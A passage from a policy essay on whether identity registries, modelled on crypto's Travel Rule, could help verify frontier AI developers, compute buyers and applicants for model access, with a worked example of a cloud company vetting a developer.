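McKernon and colleagues warn against publishing the location of a developer's hardware or the names of people with access to its models, because saboteurs and thieves could use this information. They compare these details with the International Atomic Energy Agency's records of nuclear material, most of which only authorised staff and member states can read. Although the largest data centres are hard to hide, a list matching each one to its tenants and their chips would save a thief a lot of research and show rivals how much each developer was spending.

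Quillmere's entry therefore contains no chip counts or data-centre addresses. With Quillmere's consent, a seller could ask a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the company's purchases from all sellers in the past year exceeded 10^26 operations. The government office that added up the purchases would answer, and the registry would pass the answer on without storing the total.

A yes-or-no answer works here because the question, unlike a box marked "licensed", specifies a company, an amount and a period. But a rival who could choose the amount could estimate a company's total by starting with 5 × 10^26 operations and halving the remaining range with each question. Ten questions would narrow any total between zero and 10^27 to a range about 10^24 wide.

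A fixed threshold would prevent this, but a rival who asked every day could still learn when the answer changed, which might reveal that a large training run was under way. Requiring the customer's signed consent for each question would stop rivals from asking.

The office could also give Quillmere a signed credential showing only whether it is above or below the threshold. Quillmere could present this to any seller without the office learning which one. The credential should expire after perhaps a month, so Quillmere could not keep using an old one after crossing the threshold. These measures would not protect the totals in the office's database, which would be worth stealing.

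### A cloud company checks Quillmere

On 1 February 2027, an American cloud company receives an order from Quillmere to use 20,000 chips in Texas for six months. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in that time, enough to train a frontier model as New York defines it. The order has the vLEI signature of Quillmere's head of infrastructure, and the cloud company's software verifies the signature.

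The software then looks up Quillmere's LEI in the index and follows the link to New York's list, which gives the name as Fernhill Compute Ltd and has no LEI. The history in the index shows that Quillmere changed its name in January, after filing. The cloud company checks the Abu Dhabi company register, finds both names under the same registration number, and concludes that the filing is genuine but out of date. It asks Quillmere to file again. If the numbers had differed, Quillmere might have been passing off another company's filing as its own, and the cloud company should have stopped there.

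The revoked approval covered shipments of chips to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, so losing it does not prevent Quillmere from renting chips in Texas. A program that rejected every customer with a revoked status would reject the order, while one that checked only the New York filing would accept it. The cloud company's software passes the order to a compliance officer.

The reason in the index is "conditions not met", which could mean a late report or missing chips. The officer asks Quillmere for the government's letter and the names of everyone who will use the chips in Texas. The officer also calls the general counsel, using the number in the index, to confirm that the company placed the order.

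If the letter shows that Quillmere filed a report three weeks late, the cloud company might accept the order and sign up for alerts from the index about any further change. If Quillmere refuses to show the letter, the cloud company should probably decline the order. The searches would take a few minutes, but getting the letter and checking the list of users could easily take a week.

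## Can a registry help where there is no licence to check?

The cloud company could check Quillmere without finding a licence, because it could piece together a company record, a filing and a revoked approval. Whether a real registry would be worth building depends partly on how closely AI resembles crypto. Six conditions help to make lookups worthwhile for crypto exchanges. They hold to different degrees for frontier developers, compute buyers and applicants to the programmes that give access to restricted AI models:

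| Condition | Frontier developers | Compute buyers | Applicants for model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of who is covered | Nearly, among American states | No | No |
| A legal duty to check counterparties | No | Only under export rules | No general duty |
| Many firms that do not know each other | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frequent transactions | No | Fairly | Yes |
| An authority behind each entry | In New York from 2027, but it examines nobody | Mostly just company registers | Sometimes, such as a testing accreditation |
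| A penalty for dealing with unlisted firms | Not for chip sellers | No | No |

American states nearly agree on what a frontier developer is. Illinois based its law on those of California and New York, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that such laws could become a national standard in practice, although federal policy might override some of them. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's definition excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. It therefore leaves out most compute buyers and nearly everyone who applies for a restricted model. Even people who want to check compute buyers disagree about which ones to check. The November export rule starts at about 750 chips of one kind, while Egan and Heim would have started at the scale of GPT-4.

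The Travel Rule requires an exchange to find out who is on the other side of a transfer. New York's section 1428 requires developers to file, but it doesn't require anyone to look them up. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes penalising businesses that buy a model or its services without verifying that the model is registered. It compares them to employers, who must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. For sellers of computing power, the closest equivalent is the due diligence that the export rule requires overseas.

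Even in crypto, the penalty for dealing with an unlisted firm is mostly indirect. In its July update, FATF told exchanges to look harder at offshore firms and to restrict or end the riskier relationships, but not to refuse every firm missing from a register. In New York, a cloud company that only rented chips to a developer without a filing would probably owe nothing under section 1428. If it also offered the developer's model to its own customers, it might be liable, because the penalty covers "any person" who deploys or operates such a model.

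An automated lookup costs money to set up, so its value depends on how often firms use it. An exchange makes enough transfers to recover the cost quickly. Large training runs are rare, and the two companies' lawyers will probably have exchanged drafts for weeks before one starts. Access to a restricted model falls in between, since a customer applies once but may then send thousands of requests.

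### Who needs to be looked up?

A registry saves the most work when many firms have to deal with strangers. The 323 crypto firms that Finance Magnates counted in the EU's register could form 52,003 different pairs, and no exchange can know all the others well. If there are ten large frontier developers and five cloud companies big enough to supply them, they can form only 50 developer-supplier pairs, and everyone involved already knows the names without consulting New York's list.

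Now suppose the same five cloud companies sell smaller amounts of computing power to 2,000 businesses. That makes 10,000 possible pairs of seller and buyer, and the sellers won't have heard of most of the buyers. Megaspeed was this kind of customer. AI companies also have many customers they don't know, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's case showed.

AI agents could add many more customers whom cloud companies can't identify. An agent might rent a server or sign a contract without a person approving each step, and the other side would need to know whom to sue if something went wrong. Hadfield proposes registering agents for this reason. American states already require companies to register a name and address for receiving legal papers, so someone suing a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders. A cloud company could use a similar entry to find the person or business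 responsible for an agent that rents its servers.

Hadfield has a different argument for registering frontier models, which holds even if there are only ten developers. She wants governments to learn what developers are building, because the companies keep most of that knowledge secret. That is a good reason for a government to keep a registry, but the registry would be of very little use to a cloud company.

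### What does an empty search result mean?

Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for a restricted AI model, 50 of them are illegitimate (for instance, because they are fronts for a banned buyer), and 5% of the illegitimate applicants have got onto a registry. These numbers are assumptions, not estimates. The AI company searches the registry for one applicant and finds no entry.

On average, 47.5 of the 50 illegitimate applicants are unlisted. If only 40% of the 950 legitimate applicants are listed, another 570 are unlisted. The chance that an unlisted applicant is illegitimate is then 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 570), or 7.7%. The company would have put it at 5% without searching, so it learns little from the search. If 95% of the legitimate applicants are listed, only 47.5 of them are unlisted, and the chance rises to 50%.

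| Legitimate applicants who are listed | Chance that an unlisted applicant is illegitimate | Chance that a listed applicant is illegitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 50% | 0.3% |

A missing entry is therefore weak evidence against an applicant until almost every honest applicant is listed. Even if 95% of honest applicants were listed, a company that rejected everyone without an entry would turn away as many honest applicants as dishonest ones, so it should ask unlisted applicants more questions instead.

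Even when only 40% of honest applicants are listed, finding an applicant in the registry cuts the risk from 5% to under 1%. A new registry could therefore speed up checks on listed applicants for years before anyone could fairly hold a missing entry against the others.

This works only if the registry keeps most illegitimate applicants out. If it listed half of the illegitimate applicants and 40% of the honest ones, a listed applicant would have a 6.2% chance of being illegitimate and an unlisted one a 4.2% chance, so being listed would be a slight warning sign. That could happen on a list as easy to join as FinCEN's was, because a dishonest company has more to gain from looking official than an honest one that customers already trust. An LEI alone would not prevent it, since a front company can be properly incorporated.

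### Would people mistake a listing for a safety certificate?

Some customers would certainly mistake registration for approval. A developer could truthfully advertise that it is registered with the state of New York, and a hurried buyer might assume that an official had tested its models. The registry can label the entry "filed, not examined" and forbid companies to advertise it as approval. These measures should work for a compliance officer who opens the entry, but less well for someone who sees only the advertisement.

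A better remedy would be to give readers evidence about safety. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, partly because they would let officials verify companies' claims without a drastic increase in capacity. If those audits existed and were public, each registry entry could link to them.

### Developers that a registry would miss

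A licensing threshold leaves out everyone below it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* replied that such a limited licence would be especially insufficient.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, adds that any threshold gets weaker with time. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system of the same quality fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the best open-source language models when the post appeared, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of the 69 million chip-hours in the earlier example of a training run at New York's threshold.

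Part of this fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the number of operations in a training run, so a developer that uses 10^26 operations is still covered by New York's threshold. Better algorithms are the problem, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

Hadfield expects governments to move the threshold as the technology changes. For her, the threshold marks the point where governments stop understanding what developers are building, which may not be where the danger starts. An identity registry can also set a lower threshold than a licence could. Giving a name, an LEI and a contact takes a small developer little effort, so the registry could be open to any developer, with heavier duties only for large ones.

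Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder for a registry to cover. Hadfield suggests that customers' software might check a model's registration with each request, so that suspending the registration would work as an "off-switch". But a criminal who has downloaded the model can leave out the check. FATF's July update warns that criminals may run open-weight models on their own hardware to get around the safeguards of commercial AI platforms.

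Crypto has the same gap, because FATF's standards do not cover decentralised services that nobody controls. In practice, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any decentralised service in their territory that counted as a VASP. An AI registry could list the company that released an open-weight model and the companies that host it for paying customers, but not everyone with a copy. New York's law, however, does not make a company register just for hosting.

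Rules are hard to enforce against foreign developers. In *New York's RAISE Act*, Eden (2026) considered a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States whose model New Yorkers can use, and concluded that the state's attorney general would have no practical way to get its records or collect a penalty. Eden wrote before the March amendments, but nothing in section 1428 changes his conclusion.

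Hadfield proposes putting the duty to check on customers, whom the state can reach. A foreign developer would then have to register to sell to them. Authorities have tried similar tactics against offshore crypto exchanges. According to FATF, they have issued public warnings, had apps removed from app stores and restricted the exchanges' access to domestic financial companies. Authorities could similarly press the cloud companies and app stores that carry an AI model. This could work fairly well against a paid service, but not against a free download.

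### Does registration favour the largest companies?

AI as Normal Technology argues that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this would create risks of its own. If thousands of apps ran on one model, a single security flaw could affect them all. If many employers screened job applications with the same model, they could all reject the same person.

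These objections are strong against a licence that officials can refuse, but weaker against a filing like New York's. The filing requirement also applies only to companies with large revenues, so at first incumbents bear the cost and their smaller rivals don't.

The post also argues that a licensing rule would be infeasible to enforce. A rule that nobody can enforce should not keep many competitors out, but both complaints can be true if honest newcomers obey the rule and dishonest ones ignore it. A badly designed registry could have the same effect. If access programmes approved listed companies in a day and left everyone else waiting for a month, a six-month-old start-up would suffer far more than Google. Registration therefore has to be quick, cheap and open to companies of any size, and those that have not registered yet need another way to prove their identity.

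### Can a list stay a list?

Opponents of licensing worry that a registry is only the first step, and they have some reason to, because Hadfield describes her proposed registry as a "seed crystal" for later regulators. It would not require developers to pass any tests. But if customers had to verify a model's registration and the government could suspend it, the developer would need the government's continuing permission to sell the model, which is very close to a licence.

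A government that rules out mandatory licensing may still end up with it in practice. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that, before the June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that the order was voluntary in form but set up classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a government review period before models are released. By October, Conner was writing about "de facto" licensing.

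A legislature can make this drift less likely by writing the grounds for suspension into the law and requiring a new vote to add any test. Courts may also limit how far officials can go on their own. Two papers suggest that the step to a licence would be difficult. Carpenter and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* that approval rules, applied simply, would suit frontier AI poorly, in part because it is hard to define the product that officials would approve. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that American free-speech law would not rule out the licensing of AI models, but that the government would have to define clearly when developers gain a legal interest in their models.

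One can also argue that a registry should stop at disclosure. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If evidence later shows that some models need approval before release, a legislature can openly debate whether to require it. A registry should not gain the power to approve models through a change to its form.

### The sunrise issue

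Countries would not all start an AI registry on the same day. Crypto firms call this problem with the Travel Rule the sunrise issue, because the rule took effect in different countries at different times. An exchange in a country with the rule had to collect details from exchanges that had no legal duty to reply because their countries had not yet adopted it.

FATF adopted the detailed standard in June 2019. Four years later, only 39% of the jurisdictions that answered its survey had passed a Travel Rule law. The share reached 69% in 2024 and has risen since, though different jurisdictions answered each year. In 2021 FATF found that the lack of these laws also discouraged companies from investing in tools to exchange the data.

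Passing the laws did not fully solve the problem. Schwartzman (2026), in *The Most Important Takeaways from the FATF's Seventh Targeted Update*, describes a second phase in which the other exchange has a legal duty but nobody checks whether it complies. She argues that this phase looks the same as the first to a compliance officer: data is incomplete, messages go unanswered, and most of the cost falls on the firms that take the rule seriously. Notabene, which published her article on its site, sells Travel Rule software and benefits when firms worry about this problem. But her point fits FATF's finding that most jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law have not yet enforced it.

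An AI registry would probably start just as unevenly. If a cloud company required a government filing from every large customer, some American developers could provide one, but an honest company in a country with no such system could not. The cloud company could still ask every customer for an LEI, because companies can get one almost anywhere. The registry could add legal status country by country as laws appeared.

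Coinbase's TRUST network for crypto firms was running before most countries had a Travel Rule law. A few large companies could set up a similar network for AI if they had a reason to ask for the same information.

### Starting without a licence law

Large customers could provide that reason through their purchasing rules. PYMNTS's *New York’s AI Safety Law Puts Banks’ Vendor Plans to the Test* (2026) connects New York's registration deadline with banks' plans for their AI suppliers. Banks and government departments could require any supplier covered by the law to have a current filing. This would improve compliance among large developers but would reveal little about compute buyers. A public computing centre such as New York's Empire AI could help identify those buyers by requiring an LEI from every organisation that applied to use its chips.

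Cloud contracts would reach far more compute buyers. A seller could require each large customer to keep its LEI current, report changes of ownership and identify anyone to whom it sublets the chips. These duties should last as long as the contract, so that customers keep renewing their LEIs. But a seller that requires this information may lose orders to a competitor that doesn't, so the largest sellers would have to adopt similar terms, with advice on antitrust law. The November rule makes such terms easier to adopt because sellers overseas already have to ask about ownership.

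Insurance is a less certain route. An insurer could charge a cloud company less for cover against misuse of its chips if the company checked its customers against the registry. But to set the discount, the insurer would need to know how much those checks reduced losses, and a new registry would have no data on that.

Access programmes could start sharing identity checks soonest, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already collect much of the same information. They could accept one another's checks of an organisation's name, address and registration number, and each would still decide whether to give the applicant access to its models. A hospital, for example, would then need to prove its identity only once. If the company that checked the hospital made a mistake, the other two would repeat it, so the companies would need a quick way to share corrections.

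The June order offers another starting point. Developers and the government may together choose "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. If they recorded each partner under a common identifier, several developers could use the same entry. But the government would have to publish how an organisation gets onto the list and how it can appeal, or small hospitals and security firms could be shut out of several programmes at once.

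Hadfield doubts that private registries are enough. They can settle matters between their members, but an outsider harmed by a member is not party to the agreement. Each registry may also cover only a fraction of the market, as Travel Rule networks do. If AI companies used LEIs from the start, a public registry could later combine their records, which would make these gaps easier to close.
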